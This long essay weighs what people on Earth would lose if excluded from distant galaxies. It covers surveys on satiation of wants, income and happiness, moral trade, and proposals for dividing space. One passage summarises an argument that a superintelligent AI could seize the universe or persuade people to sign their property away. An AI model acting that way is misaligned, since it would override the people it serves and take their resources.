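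A modest doubt about whether moral value is bounded could make distant galaxies matter to people who don't think of themselves as wanting them. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a person gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia achieves 0.0001 of the possible value on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, for an average of 0.533. This person would therefore prefer a 54% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought warns that the result depends on how one scales the views against each other, and that no scale is obviously correct.

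### Religious aims

Writers on the future of space have paid little attention to religious aims. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom, in his book on life after scarcity, says little to people who want honour, or "descendants as numerous as the stars in the sky". The phrase comes from God's promise to Abraham in the Book of Genesis. Even taken literally, the promise could be fulfilled without settling other stars. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 20 quintillion biological humans at a time, so five generations of that size would match 10^20 stars.

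Much of religious life is also tied to places on Earth, such as Mecca and the Ganges, that a distant galaxy could not replace. People whose faith consists mainly of worship, family and pilgrimage might lose very little if they were excluded from distant resources.

Someone with a missionary faith, who believes that every mind should worship the true God, will care about a galaxy in which trillions of minds do not. The concern is about what the settlers do, not the loss of the stars, so an empty galaxy would not raise it. To spread the faith, the believer would need permission to send teachers or scriptures, and would need to send them before the expansion of space carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

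If the faith instead values each additional worshipper equally, it has the same structure as the wish for as many happy lives as possible. It may also be harder to reconcile with other faiths. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that worship is what matters but disagree about which deity deserves it. They may find it harder to share a galaxy with each other than with an environmentalist.

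### Knowledge and exploration

A mathematician who wants to know as many theorems as possible can use any amount of computing power, but the returns may fall steeply. Suppose the only way to find a proof is to try every candidate, and each extra binary digit in a proof's length doubles the number of candidates. A computer 10^20 times as large could then search proofs only 66 digits longer. Cleverer methods would do better, and some sciences need observations that no computer can replace. But the value of resources for an aim of this kind may grow logarithmically rather than linearly. More computing power would then always help, though a large computer in the Solar System would already achieve a fair amount.

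The mathematician also has little need to own the computer. Drexler observes that information is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If settlers prove a theorem and transmit it, people on Earth can enjoy it as fully as the discoverers do. The settlers decide whether to transmit anything, so she would want a receiver and a promise from them to share their results.

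There is also a limit to how much a biological person can take in. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 44 trillion words in a million years, and the Solar System could easily store that much text. If she cares only that somebody knows a theorem, this limit doesn't apply, and she doesn't need to be the one who finds it.

People who want to explore in person are limited by travel time. At a tenth of the speed of light, a traveller who lived for a million years could make about 25,000 journeys as long as the one to the nearest star. No biological explorer could visit more than a tiny part of a single galaxy. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who found life too easy might colonise a planet to challenge themselves. One planet would be enough for that, and the article adds that even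 such adventures might eventually stop feeling worthwhile.

An explorer needs the right to travel and somewhere worth going, neither of which requires ownership. But on Olson's timetable, machines could occupy the whole Milky Way in under a million years, which is less than that traveller's lifetime. Someone who wanted to be the first to see a new world could do so only if the machines had left some alone.

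### Leaving the sky untouched

Some people may want the stars to stay as they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention groups that would like to preserve particularly beautiful regions of the cosmos, though they don't develop the idea. Nothing on Earth could satisfy this wish, because it is about the distant places themselves. But it need not cover many stars. If the Milky Way has 200 billion stars, leaving all of them untouched would set aside one part in 500 million of a stock of 10^20 stars. Even settlers with linear preferences would lose very little, so the wish would be a good candidate for epsilon-magnanimity.

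If the view is what people care about, they need even fewer resources. Almost everything they can see without a telescope is in the Milky Way. People on Earth wouldn't see any change that settlers made to Andromeda for at least the 5 million years that Olson's first picture would take.

Someone might instead believe that the whole universe ought to remain wild. That aim would leave no stars for anyone else to use, so it conflicts with the aim of filling the galaxies with happy people. Olson noted that it would even require probes to stop other settlers. In both versions, the person needs a veto over how the stars are used, or at least a rule that others obey, rather than the stars themselves as raw material. Excluding her from any say over distant resources would deny her that protection.

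### Declining an aim, or changing it

People who discover that one of their aims could use up a galaxy can ignore that aim, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think many would. In their example, most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on something else. Similarly, people might accept that more happy lives would be better without wanting to do anything about it.

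If the woman in Lisbon would have left her share of the galaxies idle, taking it away changes nothing she would have done, but it does remove her chance to reconsider. That chance may matter a lot to someone who will live for centuries with excellent advisers. Forethought considers it plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI would make linear views more common, so a survey of what people want today could understate what they would want later.

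A person might also change her aims. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a "bliss point", a level at which it has all it wants, and would then have no reason to consume the universe. He thinks people are already moving that way without rewriting their goals, since consumption of goods has levelled off in rich societies and shifted towards services. With better medicine, biological people might be able to adjust their desires directly.

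Removing a desire works well for wants about oneself, since a collector who no longer wants galaxies isn't missing anything, but it works badly for wants about the world. If the woman wants nobody in distant galaxies to suffer, a drug that makes her stop caring doesn't reduce the suffering, and it leaves one fewer person who objects to it. Judged by the aim she has now, taking the drug would be a mistake, even if she felt peaceful afterwards. Forethought makes a related point about people who engineer themselves or their children to be content with much less than they could have had. It would also matter who proposed the treatment, since settlers who wanted the galaxies for themselves would benefit if people on Earth stopped wanting them.

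## Evidence on how much people want

If the first premise is right, people who can have as much as they like should eventually stop asking for more. Psychologists and economists have tried to test this with money, intelligence and years of life, though nobody can test it with cosmic resources.

### The price of an ideal life

Economics textbooks commonly assume that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this on 7,860 people across six continents. They asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it from the prizes in an imaginary lottery. They used a lottery because people might otherwise have chosen a small sum to avoid the work or crime it takes to get rich. Prizes began at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, enough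 at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that every prize had the same odds, so anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the largest.

Most people didn't choose $100 billion. The share who did ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, and was highest in Indonesia and below 20% in the United Kingdom. In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less.

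Ten million dollars is close to what the woman in Lisbon has. The world economy produced roughly $115 trillion in 2025 and used about 600 exajoules, or about 5 million joules per dollar. At that rate, producing $10 million in goods and services takes as much energy as a person using 10 kilowatts consumes in about 165 years. So Earth could provide everyone with the life that the typical answer describes.

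The minority who chose $100 billion were more likely to be young and live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence more. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and think of themselves mainly as members of a group. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. Neither did a country's level of economic development, which counts against the idea that economic growth alone turns unlimited wants into limited ones.

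These people were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others. But when Bain and Bongiorno asked everyone to rank their values, these people ranked helping others no higher than the other respondents did. Charity may just be what comes to mind when people have to think of a use for $100 billion. So we can't tell from the survey how many of them have a moral aim that could use up a galaxy.

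Some economists replied that better evidence already existed. Richard Easterlin, an economist who studied happiness, had used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 and asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The goods included a second car, travel and a holiday home. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, however much their incomes rose. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) analysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third already had everything they wanted on the list, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants.

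A list of ten goods can't settle the matter, since someone who owns all ten may still want something else, such as a yacht. The survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that only about half wanted either, though the proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. The article is a polemic by a party to the dispute, but it quotes a journal editor and economics professor who rejected the new paper partly because so few economists believe in literal non-satiation. If he is right, the two sides disagree less than the textbooks suggest.

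### Long lives and trips to space

People's other ideals are modest too. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked two groups, of 2,392 and 6,239 people, what levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and longevity they would choose if they could have any level. According to the publisher's summary, the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, the median ideal IQ was about 130, which roughly one person in fifty already reaches. The median ideal lifespan was about 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people were offered an imaginary pill that guaranteed eternal youth.

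Hornsey and colleagues also found that people asked for less of everything in "holistic" cultures, where people put more emphasis on contradiction, change and context. So at least some of this modesty is probably learned, and a different upbringing might remove it.

Other surveys on longer lives give mixed results. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more. Of these, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought most other people would want them. Pew didn't promise respondents good health. When Donner and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans to choose a lifespan and guaranteed that they would stay mentally and physically healthy, a large majority chose 120 years or more. Many people who turn down a longer life may do so because they expect to spend the extra years in poor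 health.

Few people seem eager to live in space. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew survey of 10,329 American adults in which 35% were interested in orbiting Earth and 65% were not. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, *Space tourism?*, put interest at 42%. In April 2026, YouGov's *Americans' favorite planet other than Earth* found that 19% of 1,105 American citizens would definitely or probably live in a Moon colony if they could, while 68% would not. However, 47% would visit if guaranteed a safe return, so fear of dying on the way probably explains some of the reluctance.

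Many people who don't want to go to space themselves still care which country leads there. In Kennedy and Tyson's survey, 69% said it was essential for the United States to remain a world leader in space, about twice as many as wanted to go into orbit. Only 11% thought sending astronauts to Mars should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 60% for monitoring asteroids that might hit Earth. Respondents apparently valued space more for safety and national standing than as a place to go. That fits the first premise well but is a problem for the third, which counts only what people would have used.

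### Whether happiness levels off

Surveys of ideals measure what people think would satisfy them, while research on income and happiness measures how satisfied they are with what they have. For a decade, that research seemed to show that extra money stopped making people happier above quite a low income.

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone poll of Americans. They separated how people judged their lives as a whole from how they had felt the day before. Judgments of life kept improving with income, but day-to-day feelings stopped improving at an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year.

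*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used a phone app instead. The app prompted 33,391 employed Americans at random moments to mark how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected 1.7 million answers. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, at almost exactly the same rate above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from using yes-or-no questions. Most people on good incomes were already giving the happiest possible answers, so they could not report feeling better still.

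Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked through the disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three found both patterns in the app data. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. They suggest that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, happiness kept rising steadily with income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

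A steady rise with the logarithm of income means that going from $20,000 to $60,000 brings the same gain in well-being as going from $60,000 to $180,000, which is not satiation. If η were 1.26, as the older surveys suggested, the second tripling would bring 25% less gain than the first. Killingsworth's results therefore fit logarithmic utility better, and they count against the first premise if the pattern holds for resources on the scale of other stars.

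However, the pattern can't continue that far on the scale he used. Median happiness is only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, according to Killingsworth and colleagues. That is about 1.2 points for each of four doublings of income. Going from 10 kilowatts to a share of the Sun takes 42 doublings, which would add about 52 points. Someone who started in the middle of the scale would reach the top just before getting a full share of the Sun, and most people start above the middle. Either happiness levels off before people have more than their share of the Sun, or it keeps rising beyond what the scale can record. We can't tell which from the study, because only 1.2% of the sample earned more than $500,000.

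The effect is also small compared with that of everyday circumstances. Kahneman and Deaton estimate that a fourfold difference in income affects a person's mood about as much as whether it is the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relation between income and daily happiness.

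### Happiness among the very rich

In 2024 Killingsworth extended the comparison to people with far more money. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale. People earning about $15,000 a year scored just above 4, those earning around $100,000 scored about 4.6, and people worth millions or billions scored between 5.5 and 6. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* reports that the gap in life satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle- and low-income people.

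The wealthy groups came from older studies that had recruited participants differently. In one, only 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans took part. The other, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), analysed two surveys of about 2,000 millionaires each in 17 countries. In the first survey, average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across four wealth bands, although people in the top band had at least five times as much wealth as people in the bottom one. A similar proportional rise among ordinary earners goes with a gain of about half a point.

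The curve looks nearly flat among millionaires but very steep between them and everyone else. It would be odd for money alone to produce that shape, so some of the steepness probably reflects other differences between the samples, such as the millionaires' age or the sort of person who becomes one.

Lotteries give better evidence of cause and effect, because chance decides who becomes rich. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) compared Swedes who had won large prizes with similar players who hadn't. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So money does seem to make people more satisfied with their lives, at least up to the size of a lottery prize.

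Killingsworth also found that people with higher incomes felt more in control of their lives, and that this sense of control statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. If money makes people happier mostly by giving them control, owning a galaxy would make someone on Earth happier mainly if it gave her more control over her own life.

### Wanting more than the neighbours

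Some wants depend on what other people have. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative needs. We feel absolute needs regardless of other people's situation, and Keynes thought growth could soon satisfy them. We feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts us above others. These may be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

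In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how many others have them or whose supply has a fixed limit. Examples include a quiet beach and a degree that stands out to employers. Growth can't give everyone a quiet beach. Hirsch compared the problem to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

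Solnick and Hemenway (1998) tried to measure how much people care about having more than others. They asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their possible income to be richer than everyone else. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, where most people preferred more time off even if others got more than they did.

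These were hypothetical choices, but a field experiment supports the same conclusion. Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. *Income and Well-Being* compared absolute and relative income directly and found that only relative income increased positive emotions, though both reduced negative ones.

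At any given time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people in the same country, but Easterlin found that average happiness did not rise in the long run as countries grew richer. One common explanation for this, the Easterlin paradox, is that people mainly care about how their income ranks against others', and growth can't raise everybody's rank. Economists still argue about whether the paradox is real. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends it against what he regards as misconceptions, while *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, finds that people's satisfaction and moods tend to improve as their own country's economy grows.

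Research suggests that people compare themselves with those they know. Luttmer (2005) found that Americans were less happy when their neighbours earned more, and that the effect was stronger for those who socialised with their neighbours. The philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly observed in 1930 that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. Someone on Earth might therefore be bothered less by a galaxy belonging to a settler in Andromeda, whom they could never meet or hear from in their lifetime, than by a neighbour's bigger house.

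The owner of a distant galaxy could still live next door. A person without a galaxy might mind a good deal if half the people on her street held titles to one, even if the titles had no practical use. If nobody in her city held one, she would have no neighbour to envy. How much status she would lose by being excluded therefore depends mostly on whether the people around her are excluded too. Handing out more galaxies wouldn't necessarily help, because neighbours who all owned one would soon compare how many stars each galaxy had.

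Hirsch's argument raises a more practical worry, which applies even to someone who never feels envy. Suppose a woman wants a house by the sea near Lisbon, where the coast is limited. If her neighbour could turn a galaxy into money that people on Earth accepted, he could outbid her. She would lose something she wanted for its own sake because his wealth had grown and hers hadn't.

### What people do when they get rich

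The very rich come closest to being able to have whatever they want, and Forethought's figures on billionaires' giving suggest that they mostly keep accumulating wealth. Even those who have promised to give seem to find it hard to give as fast as their wealth grows. The Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that the combined wealth of the 32 original American signatories who were still billionaires had grown 166% after inflation.

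People can keep accumulating wealth without wanting to consume more. Buffett wrote in his pledge that spending more than 1% of his wealth on his family would make them no happier, while the other 99% could do a great deal for other people. Others may hold on to their money because selling shares would mean giving up control of a company, or because they care about their place on the Forbes list. Few people, if any, seem to keep $100 billion so that they can consume more. This behaviour supports the view that the desire to consume can be satisfied, but it also shows that people can want enormous resources for other reasons.

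In the second survey that Donnelly and colleagues analysed, people worth at least $10 million rated their happiness at about 8 out of 10, although most people in Bain and Bongiorno's study thought $10 million would buy an ideal life. Millionaires who rated themselves at 8 or lower were asked how much more wealth would take them to a perfect 10. The most common answer was ten times as much, and the pattern of answers was the same whether they had $1 million or more than $10 million. These answers may overstate how insatiable millionaires' wants are, because the question left out anyone who had already said that no increase would make them even one point happier. That was the most common answer to the earlier question, at 37%.

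Sudden wealth doesn't seem to turn people towards causes either. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) found that Swedish lottery winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, but found no evidence that the money changed their moral values. These prizes were tiny compared with the resources of the Solar System, and the winners may still have had plenty of personal uses for the money.

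If selfish wants were easy to satisfy, economic growth should by now have led people in rich countries to work much less or give away much more. Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold in the century to 2030, and that people would then work about 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about living standards, but most full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. Americans have given about 2% of national output to charity each year since the 1970s, although output per person has more than doubled.

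On balance, growth so far has not satisfied most people's wants for themselves. Defenders of satiation can point out that governments in rich countries now spend about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, far more than in 1930, and that voters have mostly supported this. But much of that money insures the voters themselves, so it is weak evidence of generosity. Growth so far has also been small compared with what may be possible. A sixfold rise is between two and three doublings, while 42 doublings separate the woman in Lisbon from her share of the Sun.

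### Imaginary prizes and sour grapes

The largest prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, $100 billion, is also tiny by this standard. At today's ratio of energy to output, the woman's share of the Sun would provide the energy behind that much in goods in about 14 seconds. The survey would count anyone who chose that prize as having unlimited wants, whether they would be fully satisfied by a minute of that sunlight or wanted every star within reach. The prizes were also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by choosing $10 million rather than $100 billion. Had the money been real, some people might have taken the larger sum just in case.

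A deeper difficulty is that people tend to want what they think they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) names this problem after Aesop's fable, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, because an option is out of reach, unlike the wants of someone who chooses to be content with less. Elster thought that satisfying adaptive preferences was a poor guide to justice, since a society could then make people content by taking their options away.

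Some people in these surveys seem to give modest answers because they have adjusted their wants to what they think they can get. The lifespan people call ideal is only a little longer than the one they can expect, and it rises by thirty years when the question includes a hypothetical pill. A person who has never imagined owning a galaxy can easily say she doesn't want one. Adaptation can also push wants upwards, as it may have done with the millionaires who said they needed ten times as much, whatever they had. If so, people who owned galaxies would soon find it hard to imagine living without them, and their distress at losing one would be no better as evidence than the indifference of people who had never owned one.

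Elster's fable suggests testing whether the fox still refuses the grapes when he can reach them. For the woman in Lisbon, the test would be to give her a recognised claim, which she could keep or sell, to some distant galaxies and see what price she asked.

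## What a claim on distant galaxies is worth to someone who stays on Earth

The woman in Lisbon may have no use for a distant galaxy, but somebody else might pay her for her claim to it. The third premise, that people lose only what they would have used, doesn't account for this. If she would have sold her claim, exclusion costs her the price she would have got. If she would have turned down every offer, the claim was worth more to her than the best offer, so she loses at least that much.

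### A bargain over the Milky Way

In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a few are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and makes it a happy, free place, while the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Each group gets a future it considers very close to the best possible.

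Suppose that the utilitarians start with 1% of every galaxy and trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of about 4 billion other galaxies. Both sides gain, but the utilitarians gain far more. They end up with nearly a hundred times as much of what they want, while the majority gives up galaxies it had no plans for and increases its share of the Milky Way from 99% to 100%.

This is a moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral values. People can already make small ones. Someone who hates to see birds in cages can pay for a bird and set it free. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

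Moral trade works because people want different things. Forethought expects groups to differ over where and how soon they want resources, and over how much risk they will accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a galaxy. The woman in Lisbon wants things on Earth within her lifetime. A utilitarian who doesn't mind where or when happy people live could give her those things in exchange for her galaxies. Forethought also expects advanced AI to help by spotting possible deals, negotiating them with little effort and drawing up contracts that neither side can break.

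Two groups with linear preferences have much less to offer each other. If one wants as much bliss as possible, the other wants as much wisdom as possible, and each holds half the galaxies, then neither can gain a galaxy without the other losing one. Both could do better by filling every galaxy with people who are blissful and wise, but only if this produced more than half the bliss and more than half the wisdom that all the galaxies could produce if devoted to either one alone. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, because the best use of resources on one such view is probably very different from the best use on another.

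Several groups might therefore bid against each other for an Earth-based seller's claim, which would raise the price. But she couldn't assume that the winner shared her values. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view and wants to act on it, such people will make up only about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences. Some of the others may want to build shrines to themselves. If she cares what happens in her galaxies, she might put conditions in the contract, such as a ban on cruelty, even if they lowered the price.

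Threats can make bargaining worse than no bargaining. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Bob could sell a claim on distant galaxies, but Alice could also demand it from him. People who care about suffering could lose their galaxies this way and receive nothing in return. On views that weigh suffering heavily, a few carried-out threats could outweigh all the good that trade achieved.

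### The argument over who will own the galaxies

People can only sell claims they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, on present trends, most people would end up with almost nothing to sell. Capital, they explain, is everything productive except labour, such as machines and buildings, and until now it has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulated machines, each machine earned less and wages rose, which helped keep the owners' share of income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. Once AI and robots can do all the work, that share could rise towards 100%.

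Income would then depend on how much capital a person owned. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, inequality would probably keep growing. The only remedy they see is a steeply progressive global tax on capital. When Patel shared the essay, he predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

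The blogger Scott Alexander had considered a similar future in early 2025 and found it less alarming. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he pointed out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and, by his count, 400 billion stars in the Milky Way. The billionaires could not populate those star systems by themselves, so they might have to compete for settlers by offering good living conditions.

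Alexander answered the new essay within days in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which teased well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass". He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Even if a few oligarchs ended up owning everything, Alexander wrote, the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

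Many readers disliked the joke, so Alexander restated his argument with numbers in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government redistributed 1% of all wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%.

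This is epsilon-magnanimity with a named donor, and it answers the fear of poverty fairly convincingly. But a person who is given a moon depends on the giver. Someone who held a claim could demand payment for it, and Alexander's numbers don't show how much a person would lose by having no claim to sell. He granted that some people would mind if their neighbour's moon was 20% bigger, and that rule by a few oligarchs would threaten democracy and freedom even if nobody was poor.

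In January 2026 Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* challenged an assumption that Trammell, Patel and Alexander had all been willing to make, that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Lermen argued that such rights last only as long as somebody powerful upholds them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took their gold. A superintelligent AI would have a far greater advantage over people and could keep the universe for itself. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. And if it cared about humanity, it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

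Alexander replied in the comments that AI companies are trying to build systems that follow the law and written rules, rather than systems that redistribute wealth on their own judgement. If the companies succeed, policymakers and rich investors will want to preserve the system of money and property, and nobody will have much time to replace it. He defended this only as one of many possible futures. *Dos Capital*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, listed the assumptions that their forecast depends on. For example, people must remain the main owners of capital and must invest it sensibly even when machines can outthink them. Governments, or whoever replaces them, must also respect private property indefinitely, however much of it one person owns.

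By July, people had moved from predicting who would own the galaxies to debating who should own them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that each person receives a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The group moved its plans for dividing up space into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

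In the epilogue, people everywhere receive claims to resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Some people sell their galaxies, others buy them up, and those who were rich before the transition end up with much of space. Critics read the epilogue as treating this as an acceptable tradeoff for a future in which even the poorest are rich by 2026 standards.

### What buyers could pay

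Suppose 10 billion people hold equal claims to everything beyond the Solar System. With 4 billion reachable galaxies, each claim covers two-fifths of a galaxy. One person in a hundred has linear preferences and wants to buy, and the other 9.9 billion are willing to sell. World wealth is $500 trillion, roughly its level in early 2026.

If the buyers own 1% of that wealth, they have $5 trillion between them. Even if they spend all of it, each seller gets no more than

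$5 trillion ÷ 9.9 billion ≈ $505.

The buyers might own a much larger share, especially if Trammell and Patel are right about where wealth will go.

| Buyers' share of world wealth | Most they could pay each seller | Average seller's wealth before the sale | Rise in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $505 | $50,000 | 1% |
| 10% | $5,050 | $45,500 | 11% |
| 50% | $25,300 | $25,300 | 100% |
| 90% | $45,500 | $5,050 | 900% |

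Economic growth would raise the dollar amounts but not the percentages. In a world a thousand times richer, buyers with 1% of the wealth could pay each seller $505,000, but the average seller would already have $50 million. Paying in stars instead of money wouldn't change the percentage either. An equal share of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars is 20 stars per person. If the buyers gave up all of theirs, each seller would gain a fifth of a star, which is again 1% of what they already had.

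In every row of the table, the average seller ends up with about $50,500, because the buyers give the sellers everything they own on Earth. The higher prices in the lower rows only make up for the wealth that sellers lost to inequality. A claim therefore works as insurance against the future that Trammell and Patel describe. It is worth little if wealth stays widely spread, and a great deal if people who want galaxies come to own almost everything else.

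The woman in Lisbon would hardly notice a 1% rise in her wealth. If wealth affects happiness as income does in Killingsworth's data, it would add about 0.02 points out of 100. The $505 would matter more to someone living on $3 a day, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, because it is more than five months' income.

Some of what the buyers own may also matter more than its present price suggests. Alexander expected land on Earth to rise sharply in value as people spread through space, because nobody can make more of it. Trammell and Patel imagined quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beaches. If everyone could sell a claim on distant galaxies, people who would rather have a seaside house would trade their claims for the buyers' houses.

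The prices in the table are upper limits. Competing buyers with linear preferences might pay close to that much, because they have few better uses for their money. A single buyer, or a group that agreed not to compete, could offer just $10, and some people might accept.

A commenter on the scenario argued that if everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even among people who didn't care much about space. The arithmetic supports this if people care a little about space. If nobody will sell for less than $50,000, about the average person's entire wealth, buyers with 1% of world wealth could afford only 100 million claims, or 1% of the total, and buyers with half of world wealth could afford half.

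But a person with no use for a galaxy has no reason to hold out for $50,000 if the best offer is $505 and she expects no better one. The objection therefore applies only to people who value their claims at more than buyers can pay. Their refusal to sell would be a problem for anyone who expects a few rich people to buy up the universe. It would be a bigger problem for the view that people lose little by being excluded, because these people would lose something they value at more than the market price.

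### Whether people should be free to sell

Some critics of the epilogue would forbid people from selling their claims. A person who sold in 2041 would still have no galaxies a billion years later, even if she had come to want them. The critics add that unequal shares would mean unequal lifespans, though that argument is weak for biological people who control the Solar System. They also worry that if people expect today's wealth to buy galaxies later, they have a reason to get rich by any means before superintelligence arrives, and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. Equal claims don't remove this incentive if the rich can buy them. The epilogue also mentions setting aside 10% of the resources for people who have behaved altruistically, but the critics expect people to game any such scheme.

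Their main precedent is Russia, which in 1992 began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying savings and hardly anyone could tell what a voucher was worth, so many people sold theirs cheaply. Within a decade, a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. The woman in Lisbon would be in a better position because she would have excellent advice and would not need the cash, particularly if she received anything like the dividend in *AI 2040*. But if there were only a few buyers, she might still sell for too little, because $10 could seem generous for a galaxy she had never thought about.

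One proposal is to make each person's share inalienable, so that nobody could sell it, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. Most countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits. The proposal assumes that little would go to waste, because almost anyone could at least mine their share and send the output home. But no cargo could return from most distant galaxies. An owner could ask settlers to do something worthwhile with her share, but if she took no interest, it would lie idle.

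A ban on sales also blocks gains to both sides. If the buyers own 1% of world wealth, each seller forgoes a gain of at most 1% of her wealth. The buyers lose far more, since they keep 1% of the galaxies instead of getting nearly all of them. People who share the buyers' aims would see this as losing 99% of what could have been achieved in the reachable universe, while people who find those aims frightening might consider the ban a precaution worth the sellers' small losses.

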